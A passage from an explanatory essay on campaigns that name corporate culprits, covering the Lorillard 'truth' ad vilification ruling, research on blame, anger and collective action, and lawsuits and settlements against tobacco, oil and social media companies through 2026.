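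Lorillard, the oldest American tobacco company, objected to several "truth" advertisements. In a radio advertisement called "Dog Walker", a caller rings Lorillard and offers to sell it his dogs' urine, on the grounds that urine contains urea, which tobacco companies put in cigarettes. Early in 2002 Lorillard announced that it would sue. California Healthline's *American Legacy Foundation Files Suit Against Lorillard to Preserve ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ads* reported that the foundation went to court first, asking a Delaware judge to rule that Lorillard could not sue because the foundation had never signed the settlement. The foundation lost that argument because the states that created it had accepted the restrictions on its behalf, so the courts had to decide what vilification meant.

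Lorillard's definition of the word covered any expression that would "disparage, depreciate or lower the standing" of tobacco companies. Under that definition, the foundation could have said very little about them, because even an accurate account of their history lowers their standing. The foundation wanted the word to mean abuse that was also false or unfair. The trial judge, who ruled for the foundation in 2005, refused to use a dictionary and looked at how courts and law reviews had used the word. He decided that it was stronger than disparagement.

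In July 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court criticised the trial judge's method but upheld the result. It took its definition from the dictionaries that Lorillard had cited, and held that to vilify someone is to denounce them in a way that is "both unfounded and abusive or slanderous". A well-founded accusation therefore can't be vilification, however much it harms its target. This definition weakened Lorillard's case, because the company did not dispute that the reports in "Shredder" existed or that tobacco-related disease killed more than a thousand people a day.

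The court, however, defined a personal attack by its manner, as a belligerent, offensive or fiercely critical verbal assault. The foundation's jokes helped it on this point. The court observed that the young people in "Shredder" behave as salesmen offering a useful machine and call the reports merely "embarrassing". The caller in "Dog Walker" is "expressly helpful" throughout. The judges took the satire almost literally. Any viewer of "Shredder" would infer that the company had something to hide, but the people on screen never say so or lose their temper.

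The foundation had been less careful on its website. Visitors could fill in the blanks in a form letter and email it to tobacco company employees. The letter ended by asking the Lord to have mercy on the recipient's "pathetic" [blank]. Some visitors filled the blanks with obscenities. The trial judge found that these emails were personal attacks but gave Lorillard no remedy, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed. Lorillard had already blocked the emails with a filter that cost less than $1,000, and the foundation had removed the feature.

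The ruling left campaigners free to accuse a company of deceiving the public, as long as they could support the charge and kept their tone restrained. It helped the "truth" campaign itself less, because the payments for its advertisements that the settlement required from tobacco companies had ended in 2003. In 2006 the foundation was still looking for money to replace them, according to Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal*.

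## Whether a named culprit makes people act

The "truth" campaign wanted teenagers not to smoke, which each of them could do alone. Campaigners against oil and social media companies mostly want people to act together, such as by signing a petition, marching or backing a lawsuit. At the La Jolla workshop, the climate scientist Claudia Tebaldi said that people often need to be outraged before they mobilise. If she is right and naming a culprit is a good way to produce outrage, campaigners have a strong practical reason to name one.

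Outrage is useful only if people act on it and their actions affect the harm. Psychologists have tested parts of this sequence separately, but seldom to study campaigns. They have good evidence that angry people are more likely to protest, weaker evidence that naming a culprit makes people angry, and very little evidence on whether protest affects the cause of the harm.

### Does a name make people angrier?

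In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people react more strongly to the death of one particular person than to the deaths of anonymous, "statistical" people. In *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein (2005) tested whether something similar happens with wrongdoers. They had people play a game for money in which a teammate behaved unfairly, then let the victims spend some of their own money to reduce the teammate's payout. Victims punished an identified teammate more than an unidentified one, even though identification told them nothing meaningful about the person. They also reported more anger, which statistically accounted for the extra punishment.

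Campaigners might find this encouraging. The victims gave up real money, and if a meaningless label can make people angrier, a company's name and a dated memo ought to have a stronger effect.

However, later experiments often found the opposite. Blanke and Twardawski review several in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*. Two researchers expected people to punish identified offenders more harshly, but found that people were more lenient towards them. In another study, people were more lenient towards identified offenders who had littered in a park or broken a contract. In a third, people judged an identified man or woman accused of sexual harassment more favourably than an unidentified one, and were less willing to support disciplinary action.

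Blanke and Twardawski suggest that the results differ because the punishers had different roles. Small and Loewenstein's participants had just lost money to the offender. In the other experiments, participants read about something that had happened to somebody else, and a detail about the offender may have made them wonder why he did it. This was only a hypothesis when Blanke and Twardawski wrote, and reviewers at Peer Community in Registered Reports had approved the design of their experiment before any data existed.

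If they are right, naming a culprit provokes more anger when the audience feels personally wronged. A parent whose daughter starves herself after hours on Instagram already feels that way. Someone reading about Exxon may not, especially if he drives. "Shredder" avoided this problem by quoting a report about the teenagers who were watching.

All the offenders in these experiments were individuals. Observers may soften towards a person once they know something about him, but a corporation has no personal life to sympathise with. Sympathy is therefore a possible drawback of using an executive as the face of a company. Some people who watched Zuckerberg apologise to the families probably felt a little sorry for him.

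The evidence from the identified-victim studies that inspired this research is also weaker than it once seemed. Blanke and Twardawski report that a 2024 re-analysis found strong evidence that identifying a victim has no effect on average, and several attempts to repeat the original results have failed. Campaigners therefore have reason to be cautious about assuming that a name alone will make people angry, and what the company did probably matters more.

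### From anger to protest

Researchers know much more about people who are already angry. The most useful early summary, *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008), pooled studies of why members of disadvantaged groups protest. The studies measured whether people thought or felt that their group had suffered an injustice, whether they believed the group could change its situation, and how strongly they identified with it. These measures are close to William Gamson's injustice, agency and identity.

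Van Zomeren and colleagues expressed each relationship as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. By convention, psychologists call .1 small, .3 medium and .5 large. Across 65 samples with 15,855 people, the correlation between a sense of injustice and collective action was .35. It was .49 when researchers had measured feelings such as anger and resentment, and .34 when they had measured only the opinion that something was unfair. This difference supports Gamson's distinction between hot cognition and a cool judgement about fairness.

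Much of this research asked people only what they would do. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) pooled far more research, covering 403 samples and 123,707 people, in *Toward a Comprehensive and Potentially Cross-Cultural Model* and found the same gap between intention and action.

| Predictor | Intended action, 2008 | Actual action, 2008 | Intended action, 2021 | Actual action, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
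| Injustice | .36 | .21 | .39 | .25 |
| Belief that the group can succeed | .36 | .25 | .40 | .24 |
| Identification with the group | .37 | .30 | .43 | .30 |

"Actual action" is a broad category that includes self-reported behaviour, and it counts signing a petition as well as marching. The later figures for intention also include general support for protest.

An invented example shows what a correlation of .21 means in practice. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are angry about something, and that 100 people go to a protest. With a correlation of .21 between anger and attendance, about 82 of the protesters would be angry. Tebaldi would be nearly right that people need to be outraged, since only about 18 of the protesters were not angry. But about 418 of the 500 angry people would have stayed at home.

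Part of the correlation might also arise because protesting makes people angrier. Van Zomeren and colleagues thought this was a minor problem, because studies that manipulated people's sense of injustice or followed them over time had an average correlation of .37, almost the same as the other studies. But in the later analysis, only nine of 259 results on injustice allowed a causal reading, according to its online supplement. Those nine averaged .29, with a margin of error from .15 to .41. Anger probably does cause some protest, but the evidence for this comes from a handful of studies.

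In the supplement, unpublished results were stronger than published ones, at .45 compared with .36. This eases the common worry among researchers that averages are inflated because journals publish strong results and leave out weak ones. A more serious limitation is that 224 of the 259 results came from countries that the researchers classed as Western.

Neither analysis tests what happens when a campaigner names a culprit. A typical question in these studies was whether "the way we are treated by" some other group was unfair, so the opponent was already in the question. We can't tell from the answers how many people would have protested if nobody had given them an opponent.

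### Angry people also need some hope

Van Zomeren and colleagues then separated the effects of a sense of injustice, belief in success and group identity, using the 27 samples that had measured all three. Injustice and belief in success predicted action about equally well when the researchers controlled for the other predictors. Group identity predicted action directly, and people who identified more strongly with their group also tended to feel a stronger sense of injustice and a stronger belief in success.

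People who felt a sense of injustice were only slightly more likely than others to think that protest would work (the correlation was .12). This is awkward for campaigns that describe their target as all-powerful. Telling people that Exxon wrecked the climate may move them to act, but adding that it owns Congress may discourage them. Saul Alinsky understood this, which is one reason he liked small fights that his members could win.

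Anger also predicted action less well when the disadvantage was long-standing. The researchers separated incidental disadvantages, which arise from a particular event or decision, from structural ones, which are part of how a society works. A plan to build a wind farm beside somebody's house is incidental, whereas the position of women or an ethnic minority is usually structural. The correlation between injustice and action was .41 for incidental disadvantages and .28 for structural ones. The correlation for confidence in the group fell similarly, from .39 to .25, though the researchers were less sure why. Identity predicted action equally well in both cases.

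Most diffuse harms look more like structural problems than events, but a campaigner can make one look more like an event by naming a villain. People can't picket the relationship between energy use and economic growth, so a company that published a misleading graph in 2000 gives them a target. I expect this to make people more likely to act, though none of the studies tested this by presenting the same harm both ways.

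The finding about identity suggests that building local groups could also keep a campaign going. If membership predicts protest even where anger is a weaker guide, organisers who spend everything on exposing a company and nothing on local groups are probably making a mistake. A villain can help to create the group, because people who dislike the same company already have something in common. Van Zomeren and colleagues found that identification with a movement predicted action better than identification with the disadvantaged group did (.43 compared with .34), which makes sense, since people who call themselves activists have usually taken part already.

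### Blame that relieves guilt

People may also blame a company because doing so makes them feel better. *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, 2012) defines scapegoating as placing inordinate blame for a bad outcome on a person or group, and proposes two motives for it. Someone who feels responsible for the outcome can reduce their guilt by blaming someone else, and someone who can't explain it can regain a sense of control by finding a clear cause.

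They tested this with environmental damage and climate change. Some participants read that their own harmful actions were to blame, and others read that the causes were unknown. Both accounts increased scapegoating. Guilt explained the increase in the first group, and a reduced sense of control explained it in the second. In another of the three studies, participants could affirm either their moral worth or their control over their lives. The two affirmations affected the two kinds of scapegoating differently, as expected if the motives were separate.

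Rothschild and Keefer (2017), in *A Cleansing Fire*, report five studies of guilt and outrage at companies that exploited workers or damaged the environment. People who felt guiltier were more outraged and more willing to see the companies punished. Participants given the chance to express outrage then felt less guilty and saw themselves as more moral. In the final study, letting people affirm their moral identity in an unrelated area reduced the outrage that came from guilt. Rothschild and Keefer give the example of Americans who were furious with Apple over the treatment of Chinese factory workers, though many of these Americans had bought iPhones.

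People can blame a company out of guilt and still be right. A man may shout at an oil company because he feels bad about his flights, and the company may still have lied. The experimenters also had no independent way to measure how much blame a company deserves, so they could not establish whether the blame was excessive.

Campaigners should worry more that people may do nothing further once they feel better. *Scapegoat Ecology* (2019), an essay on online anger at individuals who damage the environment, argues that such attacks reassure everyone else of their own commitment and excuse them from doing more. The essay offers examples rather than measurements, but the experiments on guilt make its argument plausible.

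A study on a different subject comes closer to measuring whether having someone else to blame reduces help for victims. Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, in *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*, varied what participants read about why working-class Americans were suffering, and whether illegal immigrants were a plausible cause. When participants read that their own group was responsible and immigrants looked like a plausible culprit, they became more outraged at the immigrants and more willing to punish them. When immigrants did not look like a plausible culprit, participants felt guiltier and were more willing to help repair the harm. So a convenient culprit may have reduced help for the victims. The experiment also suggests that people who want to relieve their guilt won't necessarily blame somebody powerful.

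If guilt was producing as little action as Bill McKibben thought, climate campaigners probably lose little by relieving it. They would lose more if people who might have joined a campaign instead posted something angry about Exxon and felt they had done their part.

A large experiment suggests that arousing emotion can increase easy responses, such as sharing information, without increasing those that take more effort. In a study published in *Science Advances* in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven short climate interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. The one designed to arouse negative emotions increased people's sharing of climate information by about 12 per cent, more than any other. But none of the eleven persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less. The negative-emotion intervention was gloomy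 and did not accuse a company, so anger might have worked better.

### Villains, heroes and party loyalty

Most campaign messages are stories, and a story can have a hero as well as a villain. In an experiment published in 2014, the political scientist Michael Jones randomly gave Americans either a plain list of facts about climate change or one of three stories about it, written for people with different outlooks, such as egalitarians or individualists. Each story had its own hero, villain and preferred solution. The heroes mattered most. Readers who liked a story's hero tended to be more worried about climate change and more favourable to the story's solution.

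Jones assigned the stories at random, but he couldn't control how much readers liked the hero, and some may have liked the hero because they already agreed with him. Even so, Jones's result fits the research on protest, in which people's attachment to their own side predicted action at least as well as their sense of injustice did. Campaigners who have focused on the villain may also want to work out who will defeat him.

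If hostile language makes people stop listening, as Daniel Yankelovich had warned, the obvious fear is that Republicans would be the first Americans to stop listening about climate change. To test this properly, researchers need to give people of both parties the same facts with and without a blamed company. Otherwise they may mistake a reaction to the subject for a reaction to the blame. In a 2012 experiment by Sol Hart and Erik Nisbet, a news story that blamed no company still divided readers by party. It described people whose health might be harmed by climate change, and it made Democrats more supportive of climate policy but Republicans less supportive when the victims lived far away.

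Describing corporate deception can even reduce the divide. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker (2017) showed Americans a misleading petition against the scientific consensus on climate change. The petition misled strong supporters of free markets the most. When participants first read an explanation of how companies use fake experts, the petition no longer widened the gap between these supporters and other participants. The explanation used an old cigarette advertisement as its example. Free-market supporters may have accepted it because they did not have to think badly of an oil company.

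All these experiments lasted minutes. Participants read one message, usually without an opponent's reply, and reported their views before talking to anyone. In a campaign that lasts twenty years, the company replies, party leaders take sides and supporters get bored. A message that has no effect on the first day might work after repeated news coverage, as Ruth Malone and her colleagues argued about the tobacco trials. A message might also do well in a survey but fail once politicians speak against it. American voters' views on climate change diverged over decades, alongside those of their politicians, so an experiment in which people read one anti-Exxon article cannot show how much such articles contributed to that divergence.

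When states sued Meta in October 2023, Republican and Democratic attorneys general signed the same federal complaint. The states that have sued oil companies over climate change had Democratic attorneys general, and Republican attorneys general have asked the Supreme Court to stop those lawsuits. The accusation is much the same in both sets of lawsuits. Blaming a company can evidently win support from both parties, but it is much more likely to divide them when one already regards the company as an ally.

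## What the lawsuits and laws delivered

To sue a company, campaigners need only a person or a government with a legal claim, and a judge then has to deal with it whether or not voters are interested. Courts also suit people who want to blame a company, because a plaintiff has to name a defendant and can't sue a market. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant breached a duty to others and that the breach caused harm, and ask for something a court can order, such as money or a change in conduct.

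For a diffuse harm, causation is the hardest of these to prove. A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused her own injury. Suppose 1,000 heavy users of an app become depressed, and 200 of them would have stayed well without it. The app caused 200 cases of depression, but the chance that it caused any particular user's case is only one in five. If each user sued separately with no better evidence, all 1,000 should lose.

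Lawyers have got round the difficulty by choosing claims that ask a different question.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | How it eases the problem of causation |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, under consumer protection law | The company misled the public | A state can often collect a fine for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt |
| Negligence | The company was careless, and this was a substantial factor in someone's harm | The carelessness can be one cause among several |
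| Public nuisance | The company contributed substantially to a harm suffered by a whole community | The court doesn't have to link each victim to the company |
| Recovery of public costs | The state paid to treat illness that the product caused | Statistics about a population can replace individual medical histories |

A deception claim avoids the problem most completely, because the misleading statement is itself the offence. But a court can punish the deception without deciding how much harm the product did or doing anything to reduce it.

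### The tobacco settlement

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954. The companies refused to settle and made the cases so expensive that most plaintiffs gave up. The family of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, came closest to winning. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded her widower $400,000, although it found her 80 per cent responsible for her illness. An appeal court overturned the award, and the family dropped the case in 1992 after nine years.

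In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued tobacco companies for the money his state had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Because the state was suing over its own costs, the companies could not easily argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. The state could also estimate those costs from statistics, without establishing why any particular patient fell ill. Florida's legislature went further, changing the law for the state's own lawsuit to allow statistical proof and remove the defence that smokers had accepted the risk.

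More than 40 states eventually sued. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for about $40 billion over 25 years. After a national deal failed in Congress, the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers in November 1998. The companies agreed to pay these states about $206 billion over 25 years, and to keep paying for as long as they sold cigarettes. They stopped marketing with billboards, cartoon characters and branded clothing, closed the industry's lobby group and its research council, and put their documents online. The states dropped their claims for past and future health costs, but individual smokers could still sue.

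Smokers, including those who had started because of misleading advertisements, paid for most of this. On the day of the agreement, the two biggest manufacturers raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. The payments to all 50 states come to a little over 40 cents for each of the roughly 23 billion packs Americans smoked in 1998. To protect the companies from being undercut, the states also passed laws that made smaller manufacturers set aside similar sums.

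The higher price reduced smoking. Economists usually estimate that when cigarettes cost 10 per cent more, people buy about 4 per cent fewer. An extra 45 cents on a pack that cost a little over $2 would cut sales by about 8 per cent. That is enough to explain the whole fall in the number of cigarettes smoked in the United States, from about 465 billion in 1998 to 435 billion in 1999. This 6 per cent fall was roughly twice the previous year's.

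The advertising limits probably did less. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the companies' spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, most of it on discounts that partly offset the price rise. Congress's auditors found that the states put less than 4 per cent of the settlement money into tobacco control from 2000 to 2005. Some states borrowed against their future payments, which shrink when people stop smoking, and so gained a financial interest in cigarette sales. The settlement did pay for the "truth" campaign, which probably reduced youth smoking.

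Over longer periods, the settlement's effect on smoking is very hard to separate from other causes. In 2009 Congress raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack, more than the settlement had added to the price, and many states raised their own taxes several times. In a 2002 *BMJ* review of 26 studies, Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz found that smoke-free workplaces cut the share of employees who smoked by about 4 percentage points. Britain, a rough comparison, had high taxes, an advertising ban and smoke-free laws but no such settlement. Smoking there fell from about 28 per cent of adults in 1998 to 12 per cent in 2023, while in the United States it fell from 24 per cent to 11. A country can evidently cut smoking by more than half without making its tobacco companies pay damages, though American legislators may have found it easier to tax and restrict an industry that the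 lawsuits had disgraced.

### The racketeering judgment

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written for organised crime. Sharon Eubanks, who later advised the climate lawyers at La Jolla, led the government's trial team. In August 2006, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, the judge found that the companies had lied for decades about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes and marketing to young people.

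She could do little about it, because an appeal court had ruled the year before that the racketeering law only allows judges to prevent future violations. That ruled out the government's demand that the companies hand over $280 billion in past profits. She banned terms such as "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. The companies appealed, then disputed the wording, and the statements did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017, by which time many of the smokers the companies had misled were dead.

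The judgment had more effect through Congress. In 2009, legislators gave the FDA the authority over tobacco that the Supreme Court had denied it nine years earlier, and they cited the judge's findings in the text of the law. The FDA no longer had to prove what cigarette makers intended.

### Oil companies in court

Kivalina, the Alaskan village that Matt Pawa represented, sued ExxonMobil and other energy companies in 2008 for the cost of moving, which it put at up to $400 million. It accused them of creating a nuisance and conspiring to mislead the public. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2009. She ruled that politicians should decide who pays for global warming, and that the villagers could not trace the erosion of their land to these companies. In 2012 an appeal court upheld the dismissal on the different ground that Congress, through the Clean Air Act, had left greenhouse gases to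 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

The first trial to come out of "Exxon knew" was about accounting. New York's attorney general began investigating in 2015 what the company had known about climate change, but the office's 2018 lawsuit alleged that ExxonMobil had told investors it used one future cost of carbon when planning projects while using a lower one internally. In December 2019, after a trial without a jury, the judge ruled that the state had not shown that any reasonable investor would have been misled. He added that he was not absolving the company of contributing to climate change, because "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". The ruling therefore provides very little evidence about whether ExxonMobil deceived the public, and none about the damage its products did.

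Cities and states had meanwhile learned from Kivalina to sue in state courts under state law and to put more weight on deception. The companies spent years trying to move these cases to federal courts. The highest courts of Hawaii and Colorado have since allowed such cases to go ahead, but trial judges in Maryland and New Jersey have thrown out similar ones.

The Supreme Court is now considering the Colorado case, which the city and county of Boulder brought against ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. The ruling could decide the fate of more than two dozen similar claims, according to Kusnetz's *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (2026). *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026), a report in the progressive outlet Common Dreams, puts the number at nearly 60.

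Much depends on how the justices classify the case. The National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* (2026) explains that Boulder describes an ordinary claim for injuries in Colorado, caused partly by deceptive marketing. The companies describe an attempt to make them pay, under one state's law, for emissions all over the world. Each side has reason for its description, because states have long handled deception, while the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated pollution that crosses state lines as a federal matter.

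Describing the wrong as deception helps Boulder in court but may reduce the damages it wins, because a strict judge could limit them to the extra warming that the deception caused. A company that had told the truth since 1977 would still have sold a great deal of oil, so the extra warming is only part of what its products caused, and nobody has a good estimate of how large a part.

CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reported that Justice Brett Kavanaugh pressed the point about federal law at the hearing on 5 October 2026. Common Dreams reported that Justice Elena Kagan called the climate suits "Chapter 3" after the tobacco and opioid cases and asked why federal law would block only the climate suits. The companies could answer that Mississippi sued over cigarettes smoked in Mississippi, whereas the carbon dioxide that warms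 Boulder is emitted all over the world.

The justices may not reach that argument. Several asked whether they could hear the case before the Colorado courts had finished with it. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in other energy companies, did not take part, so the court could also split 4–4, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. Either outcome would let Boulder continue its case without settling the law for anyone else. A decision is not expected before spring 2027, according to Aspen Public Radio's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026).

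The federal government has sided with the oil companies while giving up its own powers to limit greenhouse gas emissions. In 2026 the EPA withdrew its finding that these gases endanger health, which was the basis for regulating them. If the companies win, a federal law could still stop states from claiming damages for these emissions, even though the government no longer uses that law to limit them.

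Vermont and New York have tried to charge fossil fuel companies without having to prove that anybody lied. In 2024 both passed "climate superfund" laws, named after the federal programme that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. Each law charges companies whose fossil fuels have released more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases since a set date, in proportion to their share of emissions. This relies on the kind of company-by-company accounting that Richard Heede did. New York wants to collect $75 billion over 25 years, while Vermont told its officials to work out what climate change has cost the state. In principle, the states can charge Saudi Aramco as well as ExxonMobil.

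The Justice Department sued both states in May 2025, and business groups and Republican-led states brought their own challenges. The challengers argue, much as the companies do against Boulder, that one state can't charge for worldwide emissions. A Supreme Court ruling for the companies would therefore strengthen the case against the superfund laws. Eighteen years after Kivalina sued, no American court is known to have made an oil company pay for damage from climate change.

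### How lawyers got past Section 230

Social media companies have a defence that cigarette and oil companies lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A girl who starves herself after seeing thousands of posts about dieting can't usually sue Instagram over the posts, but she can sue over the features that kept her looking at them, such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications at night, because the company designed those features.

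The first such case to reach a jury concerned Kaley, a young Californian who had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine. It was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides estimate the value of thousands of others. Her lawyers had to prove that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, and the judge told jurors to ignore the content she had seen, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (2026). On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. Half was punitive damages, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

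Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Both companies appealed in July.

They have a reasonable argument, because an endless feed does harm only when it contains something people want to see. The plaintiffs can reply that the same posts would do less harm on an app that made it easier for a child to stop. Both points are true, and the appeal judges will have to decide whether the company is liable for harm that depends on both design and content, or whether its immunity covers that harm. In the states' case against Meta, a federal appeal court held that it lacked jurisdiction to rule on Section 230 at that stage, according to *Meta Reaches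 $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), a comment by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the states.

### New Mexico's two cases

New Mexico sued Meta on its own in December 2023. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the complaint focused on Meta's safety claims and design and avoided treating the company as a publisher. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and fined Meta the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million.

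A judge then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury and ruled for the state on 6 August. As *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains, it did not help Meta that teenagers use other apps or that New Mexico's teenagers have many other troubles. The judge compared Meta to a polluting factory, which has to deal with its own smoke even if other factories are nearby and the neighbours already have weak lungs. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million for mental health screening, treatment and education, and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.

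That is three hours a day, which may not bother most teenagers. The order covers only children in New Mexico. Education Week (2026) reported that Meta had no deadline for the new features and planned to appeal. The judge also left legislators to decide some of the state's requests, such as changes to addictive feeds, partly because a rule binding only Meta could distort competition.

New Mexico's second case led to a far larger penalty, which a judge set at $25 billion on 21 October 2026. The case began after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, collected data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. In September a jury had found that Facebook broke consumer protection law more than 43 million times by making misleading statements about privacy and how it dealt with misinformation and hate speech.

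The jury's count came to roughly 20 violations for each of the state's 2.1 million or so residents, and the judge imposed a penalty of about $580 per violation. The state's lawyers had argued that the company's public statements deceived the whole population, including people who didn't use Facebook. Meta's lawyer objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican had seen the statements or suffered from them, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. In Kaley's case, a jury did find an injury, and the award was less than a four-thousandth of New Mexico's.

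New Mexico may never receive most of the $25 billion penalty. Meta is appealing, and legal experts cited in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) say it has a strong basis for seeking a reduction. A state can win more easily when it doesn't have to prove harm, but if it hasn't proved harm, it will find a high penalty harder to defend on appeal.

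### The multistate settlement

The largest agreement on children's safety came from the federal case that states brought against Meta in 2023. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that the company's internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences much more often than it admitted in public. On 26 August, a day after Adam Mosseri testified, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general while denying their allegations.

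According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), the judge approved the deal within hours. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, though other reports put the total at $18 billion. It will limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts these limits. It will also hide like counts from them, mute their notifications during school hours by default, and accept an independent auditor. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

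About $5 billion of the money depends on competitors making similar deals with the states. Without that portion, Meta will pay a little over $1 billion a year, or about a week of its 2025 profit. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow", but that legislators would have struggled to win some of the changes to the platforms. Florida called the payments peanuts and refused to sign.

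EPIC made the more serious criticism that Meta can still use teenagers' behaviour to work out how to keep them scrolling, and that a teenager or parent has to opt in to a feed that doesn't do this. Many of the other terms resemble features that Meta already claimed to offer, though enforceable versions are still worth having, particularly with an auditor to check them. But if the feed causes most of the harm, a two-hour limit reduces teenagers' exposure to it without changing how it works.

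### The cases still waiting

The states' deal did not cover individuals or school districts. Morris cites a Bloomberg estimate of about 9,800 pending cases against the four big social media companies, around 2,000 of them from school districts, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. The first district chosen for trial settled with all the companies, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). So did the two teenagers whose case was about to open in Los Angeles in November. An earlier plaintiff settled with three of the companies and withdrew the claims against Meta.

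By early November 2026, Kaley's was still the only personal-injury case to have reached a verdict. If all 9,800 plaintiffs won as much as she did, the companies would owe about $59 billion. Not all of them will, because some have weak evidence and school districts claim other kinds of loss, but the figure shows why Meta would pay two teenagers $7 million to avoid another trial.

The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling also keeps executives off the witness stand and documents out of the newspapers. Mark Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Snap's chief executive had all been due to testify. A plaintiff with medical bills has good reason to accept the money, even if campaigners would rather have the testimony. Minnesota, by contrast, held out for the tobacco companies' files as well as payment, and researchers still use those files.

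### What changed

| | Tobacco | Oil | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $246 billion promised to the states over 25 years | No known award for climate damage | Up to $18 billion agreed with most states; New Mexico's $26 billion under appeal or facing one |
| Disclosure | Tens of millions of pages in public archives | Some files, mostly through journalists and investigations | Files and testimony from four trials, fewer since companies began settling |
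| Conduct | Less advertising, no "light" labels, lobby group closed | No court-ordered change in production | Time limits and quieter notifications for minors, with an auditor |
| Underlying harm | Smoking down, mainly through higher prices | No measurable effect on emissions | Too early to tell |

The tobacco payments reduced smoking because the companies owe money on every cigarette they still sell, so the payments work like a tax. The superfund laws charge for past emissions, so an oil company would owe New York the same amount however much it pumps next year and would have little reason to raise prices or pump less. A ruling that made companies liable for future sales could work more like the tobacco payments. Boulder's lawyer told the Supreme Court that states may pass laws that indirectly raise the cost of fossil fuels and so reduce their use, but this argument also helps opponents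 who say Boulder is trying to regulate emissions.

Instagram is free, so a penalty can't reduce teenagers' use of it by raising its price. Any benefit has to come from changes to the product, and a company that makes its app less absorbing may lose teenagers to a competitor that doesn't. Meta's settlement with the states is unusual in trying to address this. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the default limit for minors falls from two hours a day to one, the night-time block grows from six hours to nine, and Meta pays more. Meta's chief legal officer said that the deal's success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Tristan Harris had complained about the same competitive pressure, and the states had accounted for it in the settlement.

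## What the story of a culprit leaves out

The attorneys general who settled with Meta in August 2026 had spent almost three years accusing it of deceiving parents. Lawyers are used to fighting a company and then signing an agreement with it days later. Campaigners find this harder because they have told their supporters that the company can't be trusted, and some supporters joined because they believed it.

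### The deal that tobacco campaigners refused

Tobacco campaigners had this problem in 1997, a year before the Master Settlement Agreement. On 20 June a group of state attorneys general announced a much broader deal with the manufacturers, but the deal needed an act of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, the companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the FDA. They would also pay fines of up to $2 billion a year if underage smoking did not fall by 30 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten.

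In return, Congress would end the states' lawsuits and all class actions. Individuals could still sue, but not for punitive damages over past conduct. The deal also capped the damages companies would pay in any one year at a third of their annual payment, or about $5 billion once that payment reached $15 billion.

Matthew Myers, of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, had advised the attorneys general during the secret talks. He thought the deal was a rare chance to win reforms that no court could order. Other campaigners picketed his office with flyers showing his face and the words "WANTED FOR SELLING OUT THE PUBLIC'S HEALTH", according to Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001). They suggested that his group expected to make millions from administering the money, and the rumour persisted even after the group pledged to take none of it.

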